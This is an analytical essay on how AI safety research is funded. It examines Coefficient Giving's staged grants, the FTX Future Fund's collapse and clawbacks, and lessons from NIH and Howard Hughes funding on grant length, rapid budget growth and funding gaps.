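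The call was a small part of a larger expansion. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Most of its grants above $20 million on global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

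Coefficient Giving has also begun to recruit people who might start new organisations. Open Philanthropy had been surprised to find that funders had often taken a leading role in creating what became major non-profits. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders that opened in September, puts this observation into practice. The programme employs talent scouts, organises pitch days and pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*.

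Coefficient Giving funds founders in stages, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Founders can start with $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months. They may then receive $2 million to $20 million to run an organisation for 18 to 36 months, and after that $20 million to over $200 million. A founder whose idea is going well can apply for the next stage after three months. Strong candidates go straight to a short pitch meeting, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly and pay soon afterwards.

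Giving the money in stages lets the funder learn a good deal about a founder before deciding whether to commit much. The founder carries more of the risk, since someone who leaves a steady job may have only nine months to produce results. Coefficient Giving offers competitive salaries to make the move easier, but the founder may still not receive a second grant.

Larger grants may also change how well hits-based giving works, because the method depends on having many chances. If each project has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a funder with 5 projects has a 59 per cent chance of getting no hits. With 20 projects, that chance is 12 per cent, and it takes 44 to bring it below 1 per cent. Safety projects are not fully independent, however, since a new kind of AI could make many of them obsolete at once.

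Coefficient Giving can answer that its largest grants are not long shots. Redwood and Epoch AI had worked for years before it offered them their largest sums, and it gives such teams more because it has seen what they can do. This is a sensible way to use what it has learnt from earlier grants, but it also means that much of the new money no longer goes to projects that are 90 per cent likely to fail. Greenblatt worries that the field as a whole invests too little in very different, ambitious ideas.

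### Nobody has measured the hit rate

Karnofsky's argument holds only if hits are frequent and large enough to make up for the failures. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) sympathised with the approach but pointed out that it could amount to giving at random if grants were poorly selected. He offered $1,500 to anyone who could test the approach on older foundations, and later raised the offer to $2,000.

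The plan was to find the 20 largest funders of foreign aid between 1975 and 2000, then pick the five biggest that took large risks and the five biggest that preferred proven methods. From each funder's ten largest grants, a researcher would choose two that seemed likely to have had the most impact and two that seemed average. Wildeford and a colleague would then judge all 40 grants without knowing who had paid for them. In August 2017 he reported that the project was not feasible, because most foundations had no public digital records and the rest usually had none from before 2000.

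Even if completed, the study would not have shown how often grants succeed, because it would have compared the size of successes among grants deliberately chosen as promising. Estimating the success rate would need a large sample. If a funder reviewed 30 grants and found 3 hits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent.

The success of AI safety grants is even harder to measure. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they may work for years to avoid a catastrophe, an outcome it calls "nearly impossible to measure". Its staff forecast the results of their grants and check the forecasts later, and Open Philanthropy has published statistics on their accuracy. That is more than many funders do. But a grant investigator can correctly predict that a team will hire five people and publish a paper without learning whether the paper made AI safer.

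The Redwood case also shows that a grant's score would depend heavily on when someone assessed it and on whether a later success in a different agenda counted. A fair study would have to set rules for both in advance and apply them to every grant, including those to organisations that have closed. No one has yet done such a study, so the available evidence is limited to historical examples showing that hits-based giving can succeed and a remark by Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who thinks it has.

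### Bets that do harm

Karnofsky's comparison with venture capital omits an important difference. An investor whose company fails loses only the money invested, but a grant can leave the world worse off than no grant at all. If the riskier of his two hypothetical grants also had a 5 per cent chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected benefit would fall by half, to 250 lives saved. If that chance were 10 per cent, the expected benefit would be zero, although the chance of a hit would be the same.

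AI safety grants can do harm, because research that makes a model easier to control or understand can also make it more useful and speed up its development. Critics of the OpenAI grant make a broader version of the same complaint. The ability to withdraw quickly doesn't help much with this problem, because a funder can stop paying a laboratory but can't take back the staff, reputation or technology that its money helped to build.

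Acting without consensus adds to the risk of funding harmful projects. If five funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 41 per cent. A funder that hears many objections to a grant may have found a neglected opportunity, as Karnofsky hopes, or it may be the one that misjudged the project.

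Coefficient Giving accepts that nearly all ambitious grants could turn out badly, so it considers how much damage a project could do if badly misguided and looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. In 2016, Karnofsky similarly proposed using the worst case to decide how cautiously to approach a grant and how hard to look for counter-arguments. The test is sound in principle, but it relies on staff imagining the right worst case, and in 2017 few people would have predicted how a non-profit laboratory would develop over the next five years.

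### Dependence on one funder

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Organisations that appear to have several funders may also depend mostly on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the non-profit laboratory's main supporters. But Longterm Wiki (2026) records one three-year grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient Giving in September 2025, which probably makes up most of the total FAR.AI announced.

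Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision because he preferred a world in which individuals pursue their own ideas and the better ones gradually win support. That works when there are many funders, because a researcher rejected by one can try another. The argument is weaker when a single funder dominates, since a small group's mistake about an agenda can leave the whole agenda short of money.

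In 2024 Good Ventures stopped supporting several kinds of work, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, had to ask the public for money. A dominant funder can also affect grantees without withdrawing support. In 2025 Shlegeris said he would be afraid to spend $1 million on a dataset if more staff time might have halved the price, even if Open Philanthropy would value the result at $10 million. He did not feel secure enough in his funding, and wondered whether his fear was cowardice.

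More funders would reduce this dependence, but they would also give a harmful project more chances to find money. Researchers need more than one possible source of support for ordinary work, but funders need to consult one another before any of them pays for a project that could do serious damage.

Coefficient Giving's leaders have several replies. Berger told Smith that groups such as Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy, since governments move more slowly and their AI safety institutes have found it hard to keep staff. Several teams at Coefficient Giving choose AI grants, and it says they cover different subjects and hedge across different views of how soon transformative AI will arrive. It also values commitment. Open Philanthropy found that its willingness to fund a cause strongly affected which opportunities it came across, so a donor who kept moving between causes would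 see fewer good proposals.

Tuna has also tried to bring in other donors. She told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from people other than herself and Moskovitz. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the year's total across all causes at over $1 billion, so the couple still provided roughly four-fifths. New donors make grantees safer if the couple's fortune shrinks or they lose interest. But they give the field little protection against mistakes by Coefficient Giving's staff as long as they rely on that staff to choose the grants.

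## The FTX Future Fund, 2022

For most of 2022, AI safety researchers could ask a second very rich philanthropist for money: Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He paid for the FTX Future Fund, which supported work on AI, pandemics, the effective altruism movement and other matters it thought important for humanity's long-term prospects. *Announcing the Future Fund*, published in late February, set out a plan to give away at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. The fund's team included Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, and Will MacAskill, who later made the case for saving most philanthropic money. FTX went bankrupt in November, less than nine months after the announcement.

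### Grants within days

By mid-June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update. Of these, 76 were for AI, but they totaled only about $20 million, less than the fund spent on either biological risks or effective altruism. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news summary from December 2022, puts AI safety funding at $30 million, which may include grants made after June.

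The fund wanted to test new ways of giving away large sums, so it ran two experiments alongside ordinary grants chosen by its staff. The table gives rounded figures as of mid-June.

| Method | Grants | Total | AI grants | Usual time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60, worth $11 million | Within 72 hours |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15, worth $5 million | About two weeks |
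| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1, worth $5 million | Not published |

The regranting programme started with 20 people and grew in early April to more than 100, each with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The fund set aside over $100 million for a trial lasting until the autumn. Regrantors recommended promising people or projects, and staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, judged partly by whether it later chose to support the same projects itself.

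More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, even though they were paid for the volume of their grants, which could encourage careless spending. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants by value, even without giving special weight to the regrantor's opinion, but that they would never have heard of most of these opportunities. Regrantors therefore seem to have been more useful for finding projects than for taking risks that staff would have refused.

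The open call disappointed the fund. The fund gave people three weeks to apply, received over 1,700 applications and accepted 4 per cent. Staff had hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, but most of the interesting applications came from people in the movement or already working on the same problems. One reader of the update suggested that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a good proposal. The call also took more than twice as much staff time per dollar as regranting.

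More than half of the money went to grants that staff chose outside the two experiments, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The fund expected that the best projects of this kind would mostly have been funded without its money, so it added less to the field than its total spending suggests.

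### The investment in Anthropic

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was the $500 million it paid for shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeats a New York Times estimate that FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, and the Anthropic investment makes up nearly all of that sum.

After the bankruptcy, FTX's new managers sold about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). That was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid for them. The sale helped the bankruptcy estate repay customers (Fortune, 2025), but researchers who had lost their grants got nothing from it.

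### Unpaid promises and reclaimed grants

In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk described a possible conflict of interest between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The same day, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced that they had resigned from the Future Fund and that it would probably not keep its promises to grantees. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

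Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites an unnamed source who put the unpaid promises at about $90 million. Korbinian Kettnaker was waiting for $158,000 of that. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that he had begun a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, before any of the money had arrived. His funding failed in the second month, and his college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He couldn't, so he asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

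Researchers who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, it is easiest to reclaim what a company paid in the 90 days before it files. That covered grants made since mid-August, but earlier grants were at risk too. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received its money to return it or face possible legal action. One lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

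FTX's lawyers pursued the largest donations first. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post about a court-appointed examiner's findings, describes a list of over 1,200 charitable donations from the whole FTX group. The lawyers had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing anyone. They thought the smallest donations weren't worth the cost of pursuing, but many people with grants under $50,000 had still received written requests to return the money.

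Several organisations returned all the FTX money they had received. Effective Ventures was then the legal home of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its *EV updates* reports that the charity repaid $26.8 million, all its FTX money from 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, also returned all its FTX funds. In October 2023, FTX asked a court for a subpoena to get information from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX paid the centre at least $6.5 million.

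The deadline for most claims against grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Its passing did not protect grantees who already faced a claim in court or had agreed to extend the deadline, and a grantee in New Zealand worried that the limit there might be six years. A grant meant to pay for a few months of research could therefore leave someone unsure for two years or more whether they would have to return it.

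### Emergency funding

Other funders responded within days. The EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists emergency funding from Nonlinear, a small non-profit, on 13 November and an invitation from Open Philanthropy on 16 November. Volunteers also set up crowdfunding and a service that matched affected grantees with jobs.

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had never received their promised grants, and from people who had the money but wanted to set it aside in case they had to return it. It used a short form and told applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund instead of writing anything new. But it did not promise to replace lost grants. Staff would consider the benefits of continuity but otherwise judge each project as usual, against a standard they expected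 to raise. They also did not plan to insure grantees against having to repay FTX.

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for career changes by individual grantees. This is less than 1 per cent of the reported $90 million in broken promises, but it excludes help for organisations, which Open Philanthropy recorded as separate grants. Its $1.25 million grant to the Alignment Research Center that November may be one of these, since the Future Fund had given the centre the same amount. The people who received career money may not all have left research, since Open Philanthropy paid it from a programme meant to increase the number of people working on catastrophic risks.

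Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to long-term causes in November 2022, partly because of FTX and partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen, according to Longterm Wiki. The pause lasted until late January, so grantees who had lost one large funder were applying to another that was deciding how much it could still afford. Funding was still short in September 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund needed another $450,000 a month, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. This was partly because the fund's relationship with Open Philanthropy had changed.

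### What the speed achieved

The clearest case for fast decisions is a biosecurity grant. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on the subject full time. Leach also had a job offer from a law firm and needed to answer it. The Future Fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down. If the decision had taken three months, he would probably have taken the law firm's job.

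Several of the fund's AI grants also led to work that lasted:

- Apart Research started with a regrant of $95,000 and went on to run research competitions that bring newcomers into AI safety.
- Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of research. He later became the first author of a 2025 study at METR, an independent evaluator, that measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete.
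- AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey in which AI researchers forecast progress. It published the results in 2022 and ran a larger survey the next year.
- Ought, a non-profit, received $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, which became a separate company in 2023.
- Manifold Markets, a prediction platform, received a $1 million investment. Its experiments with charitable funding grew into the regranting platform Manifund.

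AI Impacts, Elicit and Manifold already existed, so only Apart began with the fund's money. It is also hard to show that any of these projects needed an answer within days. Kwa, for example, might have found a small grant elsewhere a month or two later. The regrantors' knowledge of people and projects probably mattered more than how quickly staff approved their choices, and a slower funder could use the same knowledge.

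Manifund may be the Future Fund's most important legacy, because it continued regranting. It makes grants in public, whereas the Future Fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. Readers of the fund's update disagreed about that secrecy. Some thought a public list would lead people to flatter regrantors and tailor proposals to their tastes, though one of them admitted that secrecy made favouritism harder to detect.

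Other work ended with the fund, including Kettnaker's doctorate and the fund's plans for prizes and a start-up of its own. Staff had intended to review the quality of the regrants more systematically after the trial ended in October, but the fund collapsed a few weeks later. Its favourable judgement of regranting therefore rests on less than four months of grants, too short a time to tell whether the research was good.

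### Fraud and dependence on one fortune

Because of the fraud, FTX's creditors could demand money back from charities, and some grantees felt unable to keep money that nobody had asked them to return. But the Future Fund could have left promised grants unpaid even without fraud, because it had no separate savings and a fall in cryptocurrency prices could have ruined an honest donor too. When The New York Times asked about an endowment, Bankman-Fried called his giving "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and said he did not have enough ready money to set one up.

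*Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag* quotes this answer and argues that foundations should secure their assets early, in case the donor's wealth shrinks for any reason. Open Philanthropy's pause supports this argument, because a fall in Meta's shares that involved no fraud helped to stop most new commitments for over two months. The effect was much milder than at the Future Fund, where grantees lost money they had already been promised.

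An endowment would have protected grantees from a fall in Bankman-Fried's wealth, but probably not from his fraud. If he had moved several hundred million dollars into an independent foundation in early 2022, FTX's creditors could have tried to recover it, arguing that the money was theirs. Selling the Anthropic shares in 2022 to build a safer, more diversified endowment would also have meant missing the rise in their value.

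### Donor checks, reserves and payment in advance

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and Our World in Data, a statistics website, saw red flags early and did not go ahead with Future Fund grants. They declined to describe the red flags to Financial Advisor. Other recipients missed the signs. One, a freelance researcher who received $33,000, recalls in Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that FTX wrongly told her she owed no tax on the money. She put the mistake down to the usual disorder of effective altruism.

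Effective Ventures now checks donors more carefully and has hired more lawyers. It also decided to turn the projects it housed into independent organisations over one to two years. Legal trouble at one project should then be less likely to affect the others, though each new organisation has to pay for its own administration. Stricter checks may not catch another fraud, since FTX also deceived professional investors with far more money at stake.

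The freelance researcher's essay makes a stronger case for reserves. She had savings and several clients, so she could stop her FTX project as soon as she heard alarming rumours. Someone she knew had quit a job and moved abroad expecting the money to continue, and then had to pay to move back. The freelancer still had about a fifth of her grant, which she planned to give to a food charity after FTX's managers ignored her offers to return it. She urges people who could not afford to do the same to consider what they would have to change in their lives to make it possible.

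Reserves are useful to an organisation only if it can safely spend them. A non-profit with 12 months of runway, half of it from FTX, had only six months if it set the FTX money aside. Reserves from several donors would have protected it better than a larger sum from one.

Payment in advance would have saved Kettnaker's place, at least at first. In a hypothetical example, a donor promises four equal yearly payments, makes the first immediately and has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing before each of the others. The grantee would receive 86 per cent of the money on average, but that figure is misleading because the chance of receiving all four payments is only 73 per cent. If the donor pays everything at the start, the grantee gets the full sum, although the donor's bankruptcy within 90 days could still put the money at risk.

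Few funders seem to have learned from FTX to pay grants in advance. Funders who do so lose the chance to stop a failing project, which Coefficient Giving keeps by paying founders in stages. A grantee paid in stages still needs savings or a second funder.

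## Long grants, sudden growth and funding gaps in biomedical research

Nobody has followed a large group of AI safety researchers for years to see how the terms of their grants affected their work. Economists have done this for biomedical scientists, mainly because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds so many of them on similar terms. Its standard research grant, the R01, supports a senior scientist and a team of students and postdoctoral researchers (postdocs) on an agreed project, usually for three to five years. Research on these grants is the best available check on the invented numbers in the earlier arithmetic, although biology differs from AI safety in ways that change some of the conclusions.

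### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, employs leading biomedical scientists at their own universities and lets them choose what to study. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review and gave those it dropped about two more years of funding to wind down. An NIH grantee, by contrast, had to deliver an agreed project and could lose all support for it if a renewal application failed.

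*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. It gave more weight to the NIH-funded scientists whose records made them plausible HHMI appointees, and measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

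Howard Hughes support raised the number of papers scientists published by about 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by about 96 per cent. They also published about 35 per cent more failures, defined as papers that, adjusted for age, had fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their topics also changed. Librarians assigned their papers newer keywords that overlapped less with those of their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited the papers.

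The change of topics is better evidence of exploration than the rise in failures, which people often cite as proof that these scientists took more risks. Failures rose about as fast as total output, so a typical paper was no more likely to fail than before, while the share of papers in the top 1 per cent rose by roughly 40 per cent. Citation counts also exclude experiments that never led to a paper, and a scientist who explores more probably has more of those.

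Howard Hughes chose people it expected to do well, perhaps based on promising results not yet in their publication records, and weighting can't correct for that. Its investigators also received more money and prestige than most NIH grantees, so the 96 per cent estimate is for the whole package, and nobody can tell how much came from security alone.

### Why early failure might deserve a reward

Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, had already worked out why such terms might encourage exploration. In *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011), a person chooses between a familiar method and a new one that may turn out better or worse, and an employer can influence the choice only through pay. The best scheme for encouraging the new method tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for long-run success. It also requires job security and quick feedback.

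In a hypothetical example, a familiar method succeeds half the time, and a new method has a 40 per cent chance of being good. The new method succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it is good and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. A researcher who tries the new method for a year, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 1.04 successes in two years, compared with 1 from using the familiar method throughout. But the new method has only a 42 per cent chance of success in the first year, compared with 50 per cent for the familiar one. If a funder drops everyone who fails in the first year, a researcher who wants to keep the job will choose the familiar method.

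| Result in years 1 and 2 | Familiar method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 33% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 9% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 29% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 29% |

A funder that sees only the results can use them to guess which method the researcher used. Early success followed by failure strongly suggests the familiar method, while early failure followed by success weakly suggests the new one. *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), Manso's summary of the theory for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that someone who succeeds and then fails should earn less than someone who fails and then succeeds, and possibly less than someone who fails twice. But the funder can't reward failure alone, because anyone can fail by doing nothing.

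Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory by asking volunteers to run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Volunteers whose pay depended only on profits in the last ten rounds explored more, and were more likely to find a novel business strategy, than those who earned a fixed wage or a share of profits in every round. The fixed wage is the most relevant comparison for funders because it fully protected volunteers from failure but still did worse. Security worked best when combined with a reward for later success. The threat of dismissal reduced exploration, and severance pay partly restored it. Running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from doing laboratory research, but the experiment avoids the selection problem that weakens the Howard Hughes comparison.

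The theory probably applies to AI safety, but it doesn't imply that every team needs a five-year grant. The funding should last long enough for a team to try again after its first failure. A biologist may need years to discover that an idea is wrong, whereas Redwood Research's first AI control paper took about four months. At that pace, a team could make six attempts on a two-year grant. A theorist whose question takes three years would need a much longer grant for the same protection against early failure.

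Many AI safety researchers also have protection against failure that most biologists lack. Manso's summary lists tenure and golden parachutes, the large payments that executives receive on dismissal, among the arrangements that encourage exploration by protecting people who fail. An engineer who can easily get a well-paid job at an AI company has similar protection, and the funder doesn't have to pay for it. Fear of failure may therefore do less harm among such engineers than it does in biology, though people who work on theory or policy have much less of this protection.

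Even years later, the success of a grant is harder to judge in AI safety than in biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute could wait a few years and see whether other biologists used the results. A funder of AI safety rarely gets such clear evidence, so it may rely on early signs, such as a finished paper or a working demonstration, which favour familiar methods.

This could happen with Coefficient Giving's staged funding for founders. A founder has the same reason for caution as the researcher in the example if reviewers decide on the next stage mainly by whether the idea worked. Reviewers could instead ask what the founder learnt and whether the next plan is sensible. A failed first attempt then need not end the funding, and the short stage also gives the quick feedback that Manso recommends.

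### The doubling of the NIH budget

In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, or roughly 14 per cent a year. After adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, the total increase was 66 per cent. The Bush administration completed the doubling and then recommended a sharp slowdown, which Congress largely accepted. The budget grew by 3 per cent in 2004 and had stopped growing by 2006. By 2007 rising research costs had reduced its real value by 10.9 per cent.

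Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used this episode to show that a large, rapid increase in funding can leave researchers worse off than a slower one. They assume that disruption grows faster than the size of the increase, so building five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of building one. If so, a funder that wants a larger research community should build it up gradually.

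They also distinguish the number of scientists at work from the number who enter each year. In an invented example, a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave every year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 scientists in five equal annual steps, it has to recruit 150 people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. It then needs only 75 a year to keep all 1,500, so more than half of the openings for newcomers disappear even though nobody has cut the budget. If the growth takes ten years instead, recruitment peaks at about 123 and then falls by about 39 per cent. Openings also fall in any real field that grows quickly and then stops growing.

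NIH's funding shrank, and the strain soon showed in its grant applications. The table shows R01 grants for new projects and for continuing old ones.

| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for new projects | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards for new projects | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate, new projects | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Applications to continue a project | 5,785 | 6,830 |
| Awards to continue a project | 2,858 | 2,388 |
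| Success rate, continuations | 49.4% | 35.0% |

The drop in awards explains only part of the fall in the success rate. If scientists had submitted only as many proposals for new projects in 2006 as in 2003, the rate would have been about 19 per cent. It fell to 16 per cent because they applied more often as their chances got worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which each scientist wants one grant and may submit up to two proposals. Good scientists apply once when awards are plentiful, but some of them apply twice when awards become scarce, to protect their laboratories, which leaves them less time for research and for reviewing other people's proposals.

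By 2007, 28 per cent of successful applicants for new projects won funding with their original proposal, down from 51 per cent in 2003. The others had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by about a year. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that the competition also made science more conservative, because applicants chose manageable topics that reviewers would like.

Young scientists bore most of the harm. During the doubling, senior scientists hired many more postdocs, but the number of people who ran their own laboratories hardly changed. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s had gone on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research posts. Academic careers were already scarce before the doubling began in 1998, and the extra money paid for more people to train for them.

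Larger grants also absorbed much of the money. Between 1997 and 2003 the number of awards for new projects rose by about 30 per cent, while their average size rose by 59 per cent before adjusting for inflation. NSF deliberately raised its average award by 72 per cent between 1997 and 2006, while increasing the number of awards by only 13 per cent, hoping that scientists with bigger grants would spend less time applying. But the larger awards attracted more applicants, the success rate fell from 30 to 21 per cent, and successful applicants wrote more proposals than before.

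It is hard to show that doubling NIH's budget produced more science. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious surge, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of the country's scientific articles. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. Winning a grant had only a small effect on later publications, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and the papers may have been better even if there were not more of them. Still, the evidence suggests that NIH could have bought more research with the same money by spending it more evenly.

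AI safety funding is growing much faster than the NIH budget did. Coefficient Giving's commitments to the field roughly doubled in 2025. If adjustment costs are like those in biology, new organisations will waste some of this money while competing for the same few experienced managers. Some of it may just raise pay, as economists expect when funding grows faster than the number of qualified people.

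AI safety can grow quickly and shrink afterwards with less harm than biomedicine can, for two reasons. The field is far smaller and can recruit people the AI industry has already trained, so it doesn't have to wait years for each new researcher to finish a doctorate. It can also spend part of a temporary funding increase on rented computing, which a team can cancel without ending anyone's career. These differences do little for a student who starts a doctorate when funding is rising and finishes after it has fallen.

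Faster growth also has benefits. In the invented example, growing in five years instead of ten yields 1,250 more years of scientists' work over the decade, about 10 per cent more, nearly all of it in the middle years. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of Freeman and Van Reenen's argument in Issues in Science and Technology, acknowledges that a sharp increase is sometimes better than a steady one. A funder that expects the most dangerous AI systems within a few years has a good reason to accept some waste now, but not to let newcomers believe that the number of openings will keep growing.

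Freeman and Van Reenen suggest saving during a boom by including in each grant an extra payment into a stabilisation fund at the university, which would support researchers when growth stops. Once the fund exists, it can be used without permission from Congress. Philanthropists could do the same by adding a few months of reserves to each grant, though they would then fund slightly fewer teams while money is plentiful.

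### When a renewal comes late

A grant can also lapse without any funding cut. NIH sometimes renews a project weeks or months after its previous grant runs out, perhaps because the first application failed or because Congress passed the budget late. Wei Yang Tham, who surveyed professors about grant length with Myers, studied with other colleagues what happens to staff during these gaps.

The researchers linked university payment records, which show who worked on each grant, to tax and earnings data. This let them follow people after they had left the university, which studies based on publications usually can't do. They focused on laboratories with a single R01 grant and compared staff whose lab's grant was renewed more than 30 days late with staff whose funding continued without a break, before and after the old grant expired.

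A late renewal raised the probability that someone was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. About half of the people who lost work seem to have left the country for good. They were 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year, and the effects on students and postdocs were larger. Staff who continued to work in the United States earned 20 per cent less than those whose laboratories had no gap, and earnings fell most for students, postdocs and support staff.

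In a laboratory of ten people, 3 percentage points means roughly one extra departure for every three late renewals. That is closer to the 5 per cent loss of output from insecurity assumed earlier than to the 15 per cent loss. But the figure leaves out people who moved to other American jobs, and the weeks that everyone else spent worrying or looking for money. It also covers only laboratories that eventually got their renewals, and a team that never gets one loses far more.

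Late renewals may also be more common in laboratories that were already in trouble. Comparing the same staff before and after the gap controls for lasting differences between laboratories, but not for a decline that began at about the same time as the gap. The results may help explain why the professors in Tham's survey put so little value on longer grants, since those with tenure usually keep their salaries during a gap, while their postdocs often don't.

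In AI safety, funding gaps probably have the opposite effect on pay, because AI companies pay much more than non-profits. A researcher whose grant lapses may be earning more a month later. This makes a gap easier on the researcher but riskier for the team, since the people with the best offers can leave first and have little reason to return. The loss to the field depends on where they go. Someone who joins a company's safety group may continue similar research, while someone who joins a product team mostly stops doing safety work.

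A late grant may disrupt experiments less in AI safety than in biology. A laboratory with living animals or cell cultures can lose years of preparation when it can't pay people to look after them. A team with rented computers can save its code and models cheaply and start again later, as long as somebody who understands them is still there, so the staff are the main thing to protect.

Two months of reserves would cover many gaps of this kind, but a team must have them before the grant ends. In 2024, a team at an American university would have had to begin its renewal about five months before its grant ended if Coefficient Giving's ordinary process ran at its slowest. The faster approvals of 2026 shorten that period, but the team still has to wait for the university's paperwork.

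### The terminations of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, NIH grantees might worry about getting their next grant, but they rarely had to worry about losing their current one. *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of researchers in NIH training programmes, notes that NIH had generally reserved terminations for misconduct and other serious violations. NIH then terminated the larger study that included the survey.

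In early 2025, the Trump administration began ending grants on subjects it no longer wanted to support and grants at universities it accused of tolerating antisemitism. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, counted 2,291 terminated grants, which together lost $2.45 billion. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) reports that NIH froze another 1,534 between February and August, and that the cuts disproportionately affected women and early-career researchers.

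NIH's total budget barely shows any of this. In *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, Kim (2026) reports that experts see much deeper disruption behind a total that seems almost unchanged. Congress had largely refused to approve the administration's proposed cuts for 2026, so the total stayed stable while researchers' security collapsed. A steady total is therefore not enough to show that public funding is steady for researchers.

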